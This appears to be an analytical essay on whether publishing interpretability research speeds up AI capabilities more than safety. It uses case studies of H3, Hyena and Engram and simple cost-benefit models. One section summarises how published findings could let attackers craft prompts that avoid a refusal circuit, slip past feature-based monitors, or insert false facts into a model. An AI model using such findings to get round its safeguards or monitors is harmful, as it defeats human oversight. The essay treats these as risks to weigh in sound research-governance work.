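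Nanda agrees with much of Bushnaq's premise but draws a different conclusion. He expects that interpretability good enough to explain a system would be valuable for both alignment and capabilities, but far better on balance than most capabilities work. He calls superposition one of the field's biggest open problems and thinks understanding it is well worth the capability externalities. He considers "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard for a field that needs to be large and to include academics. Instead, he suggests asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without bringing any interpretability understanding. Under that test, a team would publish a breakthrough on superposition, the sort of finding that worries Bushnaq most. They disagree about how *b* compares with *h*, and only evidence about how people use published findings could settle that.

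A commenter under the 2023 post raised the hardest case, asking whether someone should publish a tool that could explain every mechanism in a network in plain language. Another commenter, who generally favoured publishing, found this unclear. They argued that the main reason to publish is to speed up interpretability research, which such a tool would have more or less completed. Publishing would still have some benefit, since other developers would need the tool to check their own models. But the argument does suggest that the balance between *v* and *b* shifts as the field matures, because a finished method is already useful to whoever holds it and gains less from having many people improve it.

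Researchers can also easily claim that safety needs a project they already want to do. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* predicts something similar for people who go to work on alignment inside AI companies. By default, they will look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one just good enough that they can tell their acquaintances a positive story about it. The option of secrecy makes such a story easier to tell, because a researcher can admit that her project would be harmful if published and say that she will not publish it. Whether that is a good answer depends on *p*, which she has an incentive to underestimate.

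### Withholding details without restricting the research

Barez and colleagues also separate the research from its release, though this part of their survey deals with a different danger, that of attackers using published findings. Published analysis of a circuit might reveal how a model refuses dangerous requests, and anyone with access to the model could then write requests that do not activate the circuit. If a monitor watches for certain features and those features become public, attackers can look for inputs that avoid them. Methods for correcting false facts in a model can also be used to insert them.

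They advise researchers to weigh the potential harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour and to hold them back "when warranted". Before publishing an analysis of how a deployed model fails, researchers should work with the developer to fix the problem. Developers should use several unrelated safeguards and test them against opponents who know exactly how the safeguards work.

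They stress that none of this is an argument against open interpretability research. Advances in understanding complex systems, they write, have often strengthened both attack and defence, and openness allows independent scrutiny, replication and the discovery of failures that might otherwise stay hidden. They see dual use as a challenge for responsible deployment and evaluation, not a reason to restrict the research.

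These positions are compatible because the survey recommends delaying publication of particular details. A developer who learns that attackers can get around a refusal circuit can add another safeguard, after which publication does less damage. In the model, this repair lowers *h* while the finding is still private. No similar repair exists for a finding that makes training cheaper. The developer can't protect the world from competitors' use of the method, and a delay doesn't make it less useful to them. The delay that Barez and colleagues recommend therefore works for attacks on safeguards but does little about the harm that Soares had in mind.

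Even for attacks, it is uncertain whether openness generally helps defenders as well. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders depends on the structure of the field, and warned against importing the disclosure norms of software security wholesale into AI. A software supplier can often fix a hole with an update before an analyst describes it in public. But when many models share a weakness because they learn in much the same way, no single supplier can fix it.

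## Whether interpretability findings have led to better AI systems

The warnings of 2023 rest on the premise that understanding AI systems well enough to help safety also shows how to build more capable ones. A few published designs now make it possible to test this premise, because their inventors said interpretability research helped them.

Such a credit can mean that the finding persuaded designers a problem was worth working on, or that it showed them what an existing design could not do and why. It can also mean that the finding was decisive, so that without it the improvement would have come much later or never. The release harm *h* depends on which of these is true. If another team would have built the same thing six months later, publishing the finding brought the gain forward by only six months.

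### H3 and the tests behind it

The dispute over actual cases began in December 2022, when *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) proposed a layer called H3 that could perform most of the functions of attention heads. Chan later recalled that safety researchers on Twitter had worried that H3 was a capability gain from interpretability, and that this was one reason he and Hobbhahn wrote their post on publishing.

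An attention head compares each token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State-space models (SSMs), which researchers had developed before H3, avoid this by keeping a running summary. An SSM reads one token at a time and updates a list of numbers of fixed length, its state:

*x*ᵢ = A*x*ᵢ₋₁ + B*u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = C*x*ᵢ + D*u*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the input for token *i*, *x*ᵢ is the state after reading it and *y*ᵢ is the output. Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. To write the next token, the model needs only the latest state, however long the text is.

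Each output is a convolution, a weighted sum of the earlier inputs in which the weights depend only on how far back each input lies. Because the whole text is available at once during training, the fast Fourier transform can compute all the outputs in roughly *n* log *n* steps instead of *n*², where *n* is the number of tokens. For 8,192 tokens, *n* log₂ *n* is about 106,000 and *n*² is about 67 million. The actual speedup is far smaller, because graphics processors run attention much more efficiently than Fourier transforms.

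Fixed weights also have a drawback. An induction head can find what followed an earlier "door" because its weights depend on the words, but a plain SSM gives the input five places back the same weight whatever that input is.

Fu and colleagues measured this weakness with two tests. In the induction-head test, a model reads 30 tokens and must reproduce the one that followed a special marker earlier. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as *a* 2, *c* 4, *b* 3, *d* 1, then sees *a* again and must answer 2. They chose these tests because Olsson and colleagues, in their study of induction heads earlier that year, had argued that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most of a transformer's in-context learning.

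The results below compare H3 with attention and with two older SSMs, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS). The test scores come from two-layer models, and the perplexity scores come from 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction-head test (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text |
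|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| GSS | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | not tested | not tested | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not tested | not tested | 19.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded from the failures of the older designs that SSMs could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens at different places in the text. A model needs both abilities to learn from the text that 3 goes with *a*, for example. H3 supplies them by combining two SSMs with multiplication.

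1. A "shift" SSM remembers the last few tokens. When the model reads 3, this SSM still holds the *a* that came before it.
2. A multiplication acts as a gate. Because *a* came just before, the gate lets 3 through to a second SSM.
3. The second, "diagonal" SSM stores 3 for the rest of the text.
4. When *a* appears again, another multiplication lets the stored 3 out.

This resembles the way a previous-token head and an induction head share the work in a transformer.

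Without any attention layers, H3's perplexity was within 0.4 points of the transformer's, and with two attention layers it was one point lower. Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, which had lower perplexity than GPT-Neo, an openly available transformer, at every size where they could compare the two. The 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

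### How much H3 owed to interpretability

Much of H3 came from outside interpretability. SSMs already scaled at *n* log *n* before H3, but they lacked quality. H3's speed on real hardware depended heavily on FlashConv, a method Fu and colleagues devised to run convolutions efficiently on graphics processors, which works for any SSM. They took the multiplications from linear attention, an older variant of attention that needs less computation. They credit associative recall to a 2016 paper by Ba and colleagues, published a year before the transformer. Interpretability contributed the induction-head test and, more importantly, a reason to think that failing these small puzzles would matter for real language.

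This diagnosis helped a good deal in models without attention, where H3's perplexity was three points lower than that of GSS. But the difference shrank to 0.2 points once each design kept two attention layers. A GSS model with two attention layers, which a designer could have built without knowing about induction heads, achieved 0.8 of the 1.0 points by which the H3 hybrid beat the transformer. Perhaps the two attention layers could do most of the recall by themselves, leaving little for H3's special structure to add. The larger H3 models that beat transformers were also hybrids.

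Even in the paper's own results, the tests were an imperfect guide, since S4D did better than GSS on both puzzles but worse on ordinary text.

### Hyena

In February 2023 some of the same researchers joined a larger group that tried to remove attention altogether. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) starts from evidence that attention uses only a small part of its capacity when it processes language, citing the induction-head study. The researchers made the puzzles from interpretability research harder, with longer sequences and larger vocabularies, and added others such as counting and arithmetic.

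Their results on these tasks led them to three properties of attention that a replacement should have. Its weights should depend on the input, its number of parameters should not grow with the length of the text, and any token should be able to influence any later one. The Hyena layer gets these from two operations that it repeats as many times as the designer chooses:

*z*ⁿ⁺¹ₜ = *x*ⁿₜ · (*h*ⁿ ∗ *z*ⁿ)ₜ

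At each step *n*, the layer convolves the current signal *z* with a long filter *h*, which mixes in information from earlier in the text, then multiplies the result at each position *t* by a projection *x* of the input. The multiplication makes the outcome depend on the words. A small neural network generates the filter, so the filter can be as long as the text without needing more parameters. GSS is roughly this recipe with one repetition and H3 with two. Hyena therefore generalises earlier designs, including GSS, which did badly on the interpretability tests because it wasn't designed to pass them.

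Poli and colleagues reported gains that varied widely by task and model size. On associative recall with sequences of 131,000 tokens, a two-layer Hyena model scored 97.2%, while H3 scored 0.6%. On ordinary text, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters came within 0.1 points of a GPT-style transformer's perplexity with about 18% less computation, which they round to 20%. The smaller Hyena model they tested saved almost no computation.

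Hyena's hundredfold speed-up is for texts of 64,000 tokens. Below about 4,000 tokens, Hyena was slower than FlashAttention, a highly optimised way of running ordinary attention. All these language models had fewer than a billion parameters.

Interpretability research inspired Hyena and also produced a cheap way to test designs. Poli and colleagues found that the ranking of designs on their puzzles agreed with the ranking on a large collection of real text. If that held generally, designers could compare ideas on tiny models and spend serious money only on the best. Hobbhahn and Chan described a similar route, in which interpretability speeds up ordinary development, but here the useful product was a test that people could use without looking inside a model.

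### What became of H3 and Hyena

Neither design worried Chan much. In a later LessWrong discussion of H3, he wrote that researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances in other cases too. As far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to a state-of-the-art model, and no real advance of this kind had held up at larger scale.

He attributed this to the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods into which researchers build their own ideas. Participants in the discussion named a few built-in structures that did last, though nobody traced them to interpretability. These included attention, layer normalisation, and the residual connections through which each layer adds its output to a running total.

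Evidence from the inventors partly supports him. *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023) reports that gated convolutions, the family that includes Hyena, struggle with recall on real language. It came from Hazy Research, the Stanford lab behind H3, a year after the H3 paper. To study the problem, the lab trained 17 language models of four sizes, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

H3 and Hyena had been designed for recall, and both had come close to perfect scores on small puzzles that tested it. The puzzles had therefore captured only part of what recall in real text requires. Hazy Research kept the diagnostic method but built a better puzzle, which took weeks of revision. It also proposed judging architectures by the computation they need to solve a specific task.

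Attention and state-space layers are both still in use. The models that DeepSeek trained for an architecture study in January 2026 have an attention layer in each of their 30 blocks. Mamba, a state-space model that appeared in late 2023, became the best-known successor to the designs of H3's generation, and several companies have since trained large models that mix state-space layers with some attention layers. These hybrids follow the same broad plan as the H3 hybrids of 2022, but the GSS hybrid had that plan too, so it is hard to credit the plan to interpretability.

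Chan also warned against reading much into H3's failure to spread, because so few capability advances last. Suppose that either one in 50 interpretability-inspired designs lasts, or one in five. Two designs in a row would fail 96% of the time in the first case and 64% in the second, so seeing two failures should raise the odds of the first, more reassuring case by a factor of only one and a half. The failures of H3 and Hyena count for even less, because Hyena is a generalisation of H3 and the two are not really independent.

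### Engram, a lookup table for familiar phrases

A more recent case has better evidence. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, argue that transformers waste their early layers on recognising familiar phrases. A transformer has no built-in way to look something up, so each time a person's name appears, it has to work out again that those tokens form a name.

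Cheng and colleagues take their main illustration from a 2024 interpretability study by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who used a tool called PatchScope to turn a model's internal activations into readable descriptions. They applied it to the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales". In layers 1 and 2, the description was of Wales as a country in the United Kingdom, and in layer 3 as a country in Europe. In layer 4 it was of a title held by queens, and in layer 5 of the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. The description did not refer to Diana herself until layer 6. Cheng and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies, by Jin and colleagues and by Li and Subramani, for the claim that models use several layers to put such names together.

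Their remedy is a module called Engram, which works on the last two and the last three tokens at each point in the text.

1. A fixed formula converts each short run of tokens into row numbers in a very large table. There are too many possible runs for each to have its own row, so unrelated phrases sometimes share one.
2. The model fetches the vectors stored in those rows. Training has filled them with information about the phrases.
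3. A gate compares the fetched vector with the model's current representation of the context and produces a number between 0 and 1. If the two do not fit, because of a shared row or a phrase with several meanings, the number falls towards 0 and suppresses the vector.
4. The module adds what remains to the token's list of numbers, and the ordinary layers carry on from there.

Fetching a row takes about the same computation however large the table is. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows in advance from ordinary memory, which is cheaper than the memory on a graphics processor. In one trial, a table with 100 billion parameters slowed text generation by at most 2.8%.

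### The controlled comparison

Cheng and colleagues tested Engram against a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, with 3.8 billion active for any one token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. The researchers made room for Engram's table of 5.7 billion parameters by reducing the number of selectable experts from 72 to 55. Because the two models had the same size and computing budget, this is a fairer test than the H3 paper's comparison with an existing transformer.

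| Benchmark | What it tests | Baseline | Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA | Factual questions | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Multi-query search | Finding several items in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

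The gains are smallest on the two sets of factual questions, which is odd for a table that stores familiar names. Cheng and colleagues explain this by arguing that the main benefit comes from the layers that no longer have to recognise phrases and can do something harder. Two measurements support their explanation. The Engram model's provisional predictions, read off at each layer, approached its final answer at earlier layers than the baseline's did, and its activations at layer 5 most resembled the baseline's at about layer 12.

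This is suggestive, but a resemblance between activations doesn't show that the model uses the later layers for reasoning. A larger table of 18.5 billion parameters raised most scores further, but the programming score fell back to 38.4, close to the baseline. Cheng and colleagues suspect this model needed more training.

If early layers mostly assemble names, as the interpretability findings suggest, the table should help most near the start of the network. Cheng and colleagues tried a single table at every depth of a smaller, 12-layer model. It worked best at layer 2 and became less useful in later layers. This is the closest any of these cases comes to an interpretability finding guiding where engineers put a component. Even so, a team that knew nothing about PatchScope could have run the same 12 trials and found layer 2.

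### Whether others would have built it

Researchers were already working toward some form of phrase table. They have predicted words from the few words before them since Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and fastText, a popular word-representation method from 2017, used related lookups. Cheng and colleagues count several projects from 2025 alone that gave language models large tables for short phrases. OverEncoding and the Byte Latent Transformer used the same method of converting phrases into row numbers.

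Engram improved on its predecessors. The closest ones put their tables at the input, before the first layer, while DeepSeek put Engram's deeper, at layers 2 and 15 of the 27-billion-parameter model. Cheng and colleagues write that OverEncoding brought no meaningful improvement to mixture-of-experts models, even when it made them larger. In their own tests, OverEncoding did improve with a bigger table, but Engram improved much more with the same amount of memory. Removing Engram's gate was one of the three changes that reduced performance the most.

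Interpretability probably influenced these choices, but the paper also gives other reasons for them. The gate borrows its design from attention. Placing the table above the first layer lets the computer fetch the rows while it computes the layers below, and gives the gate some context to use. So interpretability contributed something to this version of the phrase table but little to the general idea. Without the PatchScope study, someone would probably still have built a table with a gate, perhaps a year or two later and perhaps with a worse explanation of why it worked. This is a guess, but the projects of 2025 make it more plausible than the view that nobody would have thought of it.

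The study also used interpretability measurements at layers 5 and 12 to explain a gain that the benchmarks had already shown. Such explanations did not lead to this design, though they may help with the next one.

### The challenge to name one example

In May 2023, commenters on Soares's *Request* (2023), a post asking people to stop advancing AI capabilities directly, argued about whether interpretability findings had led to better AI systems. One commenter thought that safety and capabilities research were too entangled to separate. They wrote that successful interpretability tools would be debugging tools "of the type known to be very useful for capability progress". They compared machine learning unfavourably with computer graphics, where engineers can inspect each stage of a calculation.

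Another commenter objected to the words "known to be" and asked for one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research had "decisively influenced". They argued that showing such an influence was conceivable was not evidence that it existed, and they read the record as showing capability externalities close to zero. Someone replied that Hyena was the usual example, if it worked as well as its paper claimed, but that an example was hardly necessary. They argued that interpretability would be useful only if it eventually helped people build and steer more reliable systems, so some effect on capabilities was part of the aim.

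Hyena did not meet the challenge. Poli and colleagues claimed the state of the art only among models without full attention, and the recall problem appeared within the year. Interpretability clearly influenced Hyena and provided a useful diagnosis, but most of its parts came from earlier SSMs. H3 has the same weaknesses, and the diagnosis added little to its best models, which include some attention.

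Engram comes nearer because the gains are substantial, the comparison is fair, and the interpretability findings gave a specific reason for the design. It still falls short on "state-of-the-art" and "decisively". Its models are research models with 27 to 40 billion parameters, while Cheng and colleagues themselves put leading mixture-of-experts models in the hundreds of billions. Being used in a company's main product is a much stricter test of a design than beating a matched baseline. Interpretability is also unlikely to have been decisive, given the earlier phrase tables.

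The person who made the challenge also proposed a way to settle such disputes, which is to record general capability scores and safety scores for any safety method and check which ones it raises. This works for a method applied directly to a model. It would have missed H3, because scores taken at publication can't measure how readers will later use an idea. Anthropic's study of induction heads did not itself improve any model, and it affected capabilities only later that year, through the H3 architecture that a different group developed.

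The claim about debugging tools is harder to test than the claim about architectures, because an engineer who finds a fault in a training run by looking at activations has little reason to write a paper about it. Cheng and colleagues examined a new design with interpretability tools, as the first commenter predicted, but only after they already had their gain. Goodfire's plan to guide training with interpretability would be more direct, because the tool would help shape the model itself, but the company's description of its plan does not show that a stronger model came out of it.

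### What the cases imply for the premise

These cases support a weaker premise than the one in the 2023 argument. Interpretability findings can help people design more capable systems, mainly by showing which ability is missing or which part of the network wastes computation. So far they have been much less useful for working out how to fix the problem. Research on induction heads suggested that a language model needs to recall and compare, but designers still had to work out how to build those abilities using state-space models, Fourier transforms and a good deal of experiment. PatchScope showed that recognising Diana takes six layers, but it did not provide a more efficient algorithm.

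Soares and Bushnaq were worried about a later stage of interpretability research. None of these findings comes close to Bushnaq's standard of writing a language model by hand, so the record can't confirm or refute his prediction. The record does weaken the claim that today's findings already have large capability externalities. In the terms of the simple model, the release harm from findings like these has probably been small, though one exceptional finding could outweigh all the others.

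The published record may also overstate or understate how much interpretability has helped. People who design architectures have a reason to cite interpretability even when it mattered little, because a principled motivation makes a design look less like guesswork. Companies have a reason to keep quiet about findings that mattered a great deal, because explaining them helps competitors. DeepSeek published Engram with its code, but if another company had found a similar gain through interpretability and kept it secret, outsiders would have no case to examine.

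## Whether a released finding helps capabilities more than safety

If H3 and Engram are typical, interpretability findings have so far helped capabilities only modestly. Publishing them could still be a mistake if they helped safety even less. The second premise of the 2023 argument is that released findings help safety less than capabilities, which in the simple model means that the release harm *h* exceeds the release benefit *b*.

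### Counting researchers

Both sides cite the fact that few people work on interpretability and a great many work on capabilities. A commenter under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* thought this made publishing so good for progress relative to capabilities that only a strong argument specific to interpretability could outweigh it. In the later LessWrong discussion of H3, another commenter argued that any interpretability advance can serve alignment or capabilities, and expected capabilities to get most of the use because alignment is harder and has fewer people.

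Which of them is right depends on how a finding affects its readers' work. Suppose 100 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, and each does one unit of work a year. Safety methods will be ready after 1,000 more units of safety work, and somebody will build a dangerous system after 100,000 more units of capabilities work, so both are ten years away. The table gives the new dates after a team publishes a finding.

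| What the finding does | Years until safety is ready | Years until a dangerous system |
|---|---|---|
| Saves each field 50 units of work | 9.5 | 9.995 |
| Makes everyone in both fields 1% more productive | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Gives each reader a 1-in-1,000 chance of inventing a technique that makes their whole field 1% faster | 9.99 | 9.1 |

With 100 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, a finding that saves each field 50 units of work lets safety finish half a year early and capabilities less than two days early, so publishing is clearly good. If the finding speeds up everyone's work by the same factor, field size doesn't matter and both fields finish about five weeks early. Capabilities gains more time only when readers turn the finding into further techniques that all their colleagues can use. The capabilities researchers can expect to invent ten such techniques, while the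 safety researchers have roughly a one-in-ten chance of inventing one. Capabilities then finishes about eleven months early, and safety about four days early.

Even that last result may overstate the harm. Someone in the H3 discussion pointed out that a goal can be easier because there are many ways to reach it, so one more way may be worth nothing to people who already have several. But a first workable method can be a huge help to people who have none. If the ten techniques all solved the same problem, only one would count, and the dangerous system would arrive five weeks early instead of eleven months. H3 looks a little like this, since the rival hybrid with two attention layers got most of the same gain without H3's special structure.

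Researchers outside interpretability do read interpretability research. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied its influence on natural language processing. They built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers around two leading conferences, surveyed 138 people in the field and annotated 556 papers by hand. They found that papers on interpretability and analysis were well cited outside their own subfield, and that other researchers built on the findings and considered them important for progress. However, this category is much broader than mechanistic interpretability, and researchers who borrow a term or an idea from a paper don't necessarily use it to build a stronger model.

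Two commenters under the 2023 post debated whether good machine learning engineers would name any of Chris Olah's interpretability publications among the ten best things to read to improve at their job. One put the odds at about four to one against. The other thought engineers learned a good deal from his work, but also would not bet at even odds that they would name one.

Publishing can also draw researchers into safety. If ten of the 10,000 capabilities researchers in the example read the finding and moved to safety, safety would be ready in 9.1 years, and the dangerous system would come a few days later than before. This gain is as large as the loss from the ten new techniques. A commenter from the University of Melbourne supported recruiting this way, arguing that academics in related fields will publish something anyway and that speeding up alignment work by several orders of magnitude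 probably requires many of them. The commenter admitted that these recruits would gravitate towards dual-use topics, but considered that better than the papers they write now. Another commenter was wary of seeking prestige among capabilities researchers, who would give most of it to work that helped them. In the example, the recruits' ten units a year count fully only if they do the safety work that is needed.

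### Gaining ground while losing time

These arguments are about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from other technologies. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack.

In *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, Gooen and Shovelain express the idea as a limit on how much general AI knowledge a project can produce per unit of safety knowledge and still do more good than harm. In the example above, the limit would be 100 to 1, because the dangerous system needs 100 times as much work as safety does. A finding that saved safety researchers one unit of work and capabilities researchers 50 would still do more good than harm.

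Soares thinks that work which advances capabilities somewhat and alignment more usually does harm, so a favourable ratio is not a sufficient reason to publish. His reason is that some alignment research takes a long time however many people work on it. He supposes, for example, that alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years. If powerful AI is 26 years away, a programme that completes all 900 parallel person-years but brings AI two years closer leaves only 24 years for the projects that need 25.

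Soares calls the study of AI minds with transparency tools the clearest case of work that many people can do at once. On his view, publishing interpretability research may speed up the part of alignment that would not have been the bottleneck. His numbers are only an illustration, and nobody knows whether alignment includes long projects that cannot be divided this way. If it does and powerful AI is only a few years away, those projects will not finish in time anyway, and divisible work becomes more valuable.

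### One tech tree

The commenter who compared AI to quantum mechanics thinks researchers cannot tell in advance which findings help safety and which help capabilities. If researchers could, they would not need to argue about the balance for the whole field. "I think it's all one tech tree", the commenter wrote, borrowing the term for the chart in a strategy game that shows which technologies unlock others. The commenter doubts that many deep insights improve people's ability to align a network without also improving their ability to make it better.

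The thought experiment behind this view is Bushnaq's standard of being able to write a language model by hand in C. The commenter similarly says that a good interpretability tool would let people understand AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, well enough to write the algorithm themselves and discard the network. Someone who could do this would know what every part of the program was for. She could delete a routine that deceived users, but she could also remove wasted computation, repair the steps that produced wrong answers, and copy a good routine into another program. It is hard to imagine knowledge that would let her remove the deception but not make the other changes.

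But this describes complete understanding, and the uses for safety and capabilities could grow at different rates before then. The commenter expects tools that fall far short of the standard to be quite safe to publish, but not much help with alignment. In his statement for the 2023 post, Casper listed several methods that tend to make a network easier to interpret but worse at its task: disentangling its concepts, dividing it into modules and compressing it. He thought it might be especially important to publish such work. He allowed for exceptions, such as tools for editing models and some architectures.

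Hobbhahn and Chan claim that capability effects are proportional to usefulness for alignment. They don't point out that proportionality gives no reason to publish minor results while restricting major ones. If the harm *h* is always *k* times the benefit *b*, then releasing any finding does net harm when *k* is greater than 1, and even a breakthrough should be published when *k* is less than 1. Restricting only major results makes sense if *k* rises as findings get deeper, or if secrecy has drawbacks that are the same for every finding and that only a large harm would justify. MIRI's experience suggests that secrecy does have such drawbacks. Whether *k* rises matters more, and no one has measured it.

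### Sorting by measurement and by target

One way to sort findings is to compare a method's effects on general capability scores and on safety scores, as a commenter on Soares's *Request* proposed. This requires a safety score that measures something other than general ability, and many safety scores do not. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that, across dozens of models, many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities and with the amount of computation used in training. A developer could therefore build a more capable model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* proposes defining safety research as work on goals that researchers can separate empirically from general capability gains. A correlation across models does not prove that any particular method raises both scores, but it makes a higher safety score hard to interpret.

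Even research that improves alignment may improve the wrong kind. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* treats reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, as both an alignment technique and a capabilities technique. The post argues that RLHF helps a lot with the alignment that a commercial product needs but not much with the alignment that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

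Others would sort research by what it studies. The pessimistic commenter in the H3 discussion contrasted Anthropic's research on how transformers work in general, which the capabilities papers built on, with another group's research on only what values a model has. The second project produced activation addition, a way of steering a model by adding a direction to its activations. The commenter argued that broad exploration turns up whatever is easiest to find, and that most of this is useful for capabilities. They recommended studying models' values, or other parts directly relevant to alignment.

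The commenter compared two projects and chose them after seeing the results. Someone replied that it is unfair to judge exploratory researchers by how many alignment techniques they have produced, because they aim to understand models thoroughly. Someone else thought that targeted research would solve its chosen problem faster, but that ambitious research is more likely to help with problems nobody knew about. That matters for safety because researchers can't target a kind of deception they haven't foreseen.

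Research with a narrow aim can also have broad uses. One participant worried that research into when language models recognise their own situation would help others build models that recognise it better. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a LessWrong post about improving the AI skills that safety research needs, gives examples of techniques that spread beyond their first use. Training models on logic problems also improved their results on unrelated mathematics tests, and the instruction to think step by step eventually led to reasoning models. The post includes a request for counterexamples, meaning methods that improved one narrow ability of a language model and would not transfer.

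Research on values can also do harm unrelated to capabilities. *Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that methods for preventing harmful output can also be used for censorship and manipulation, and matches current alignment techniques to possible and actual cases of misuse. A precise tool for changing a model's values would be very useful to a government that wants the model to avoid a subject. This harm belongs in *h* too, and it may be largest for the research that seems least likely to advance capabilities.

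### Four hard examples

The two ways of sorting agree on some findings and disagree on others.

| Finding | Scores on publication day | Target | 
|---|---|---|
| A deception probe | Safety rises, general ability does not | Deception, so release |
| A solution to superposition | Safety rises, general ability probably does not | General mechanism, so withhold |
| A method that locates optimisation inside a network | Safety rises, general ability probably does not | A model's goals, so release |
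| A design that makes models cheaper and more transparent | Both rise | General mechanism, so withhold |

The deception probe is the easy case because it doesn't change the model's abilities and gives capabilities researchers little to build on. The argument for releasing it is strong, apart from the risk that publication spoils the test. People who accept the tech-tree view would probably agree, but doubt that a probe helps much with alignment.

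Measuring a network's scores would not reveal any harm from publishing a solution to superposition, because a better way of reading the network's features doesn't change its scores. As with H3, the measurements would miss any architecture that somebody later built from the insight. The pessimist in the H3 discussion expects publishing such a solution to do net harm, but adds that this depends on timing. The alignment benefits would come early, so publishing looks better the closer powerful AI is. This conflicts with Soares's plan, in which researchers publish freely at first and stop as the findings become more powerful. Both can be right, because findings probably become more dangerous as the field matures, but rivals also have less time to turn any one of them into a new system.

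Both methods would support releasing a way of locating optimisation, meaning the part of a network, if there is one, that searches for actions that achieve a goal. Safety researchers would very much like to find it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has suggested that people who can identify a general search process inside a model might point it at a goal of their choosing. But an engineer could use the same method to make the search process more powerful. The pessimist considers the method one of the most worrying possible advances and would share it only with the leading companies' alignment teams and an outside group, who would promise not to pass it on. Neither the target nor the scores reveal this danger, so someone has to think through what a capable engineer would do with the method.

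The cheaper and more transparent design scores worst under both methods, but it has an argument in its favour that the others lack. Developers who care only about capability would adopt it for the savings, and would then be running models that people can inspect. Some alignment researchers deliberately look for techniques like this. However, a commenter under the 2023 post argued that someone who builds a very powerful system from understandable components still won't understand the system. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly worry that engineers would soon modify the design. Releasing it is a good idea only if it stays transparent for about as long as it stays cheaper.

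### Olah's case for understanding

Olah has a broader argument for accepting capability gains that come from understanding. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, reported it in his 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, warning that the post was Hubinger's interpretation of Olah's views. Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time.

Olah wanted machine learning to move from trial and error to "deliberate design", in which researchers improve models by finding out why they work. He expected this to show engineers how their systems fail and to change what they consider normal. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. After seeing an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice when the analysis was missing.

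Olah agreed that this would probably speed up capabilities. He thought the main question was whether design based on interpretability could beat automated methods, such as programs that search through possible architectures. If it could, AI would advance faster, but the field would also come to depend on understanding its models, which he thought would help alignment significantly. If it could not, neither the acceleration nor the benefit to alignment would happen. Overall, he expected the good effects to outweigh the bad.

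This is close to Hobbhahn and Chan's proportionality claim, but Olah adds that findings can change researchers' habits, which requires making them public. He had helped found *Distill*, an online journal that gave academic credit for explaining models, and he hoped to attract neuroscientists and systems biologists as well as machine learning researchers.

Neither half of his forecast has come true on a large scale. Engram's designers did start by identifying something transformers do inefficiently, but most of the gains since 2019 came from more computation, data and experiment. The safety benefit also depends on companies still wanting to understand their models after the first profitable insight, and an engineer who uses interpretability to find one wasteful step may have no interest in the rest of the network.

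### Releasing part of a result

Even when researchers can't tell whether a whole project would help capabilities more than safety, they may be able to judge its parts. A participant in the H3 discussion suggested that exploratory work could still have targeted results if researchers reported only what bore on an alignment problem. For example, a team that found a way to decode superposed features might publish the features that predicted deception in its own model, along with its error rates on planted flaws, but withhold the decoding method.

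Suppose the whole result has *b* = 4 and *h* = 10, as in the main example of the simple model, and the detector accounts for 3 of the benefit and 1 of the harm. Publishing everything loses 6, while publishing only the detector gains 2. The remaining mechanism has a benefit of 1 and a harm of 9, so its release would lose 8. If both parts would otherwise stay secret, publishing the detector is worthwhile only if it raises the probability that outsiders work out the mechanism by less than 0.25. A detector that works unusually well could easily raise it by more than that, because rivals would know that a method exists and roughly what it does.

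The division also depends on who is reading. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no general trick can identify the areas of AI that are safe to advance, so researchers have to work out who will receive an idea and what they will do with it. The same decoding method might have a small *h* at a government safety institute and a large *h* at a company racing to train its next model. A team can therefore split a release by audience as well as by content, publishing the detector and giving the mechanism to a few outside groups that will use it only for safety.

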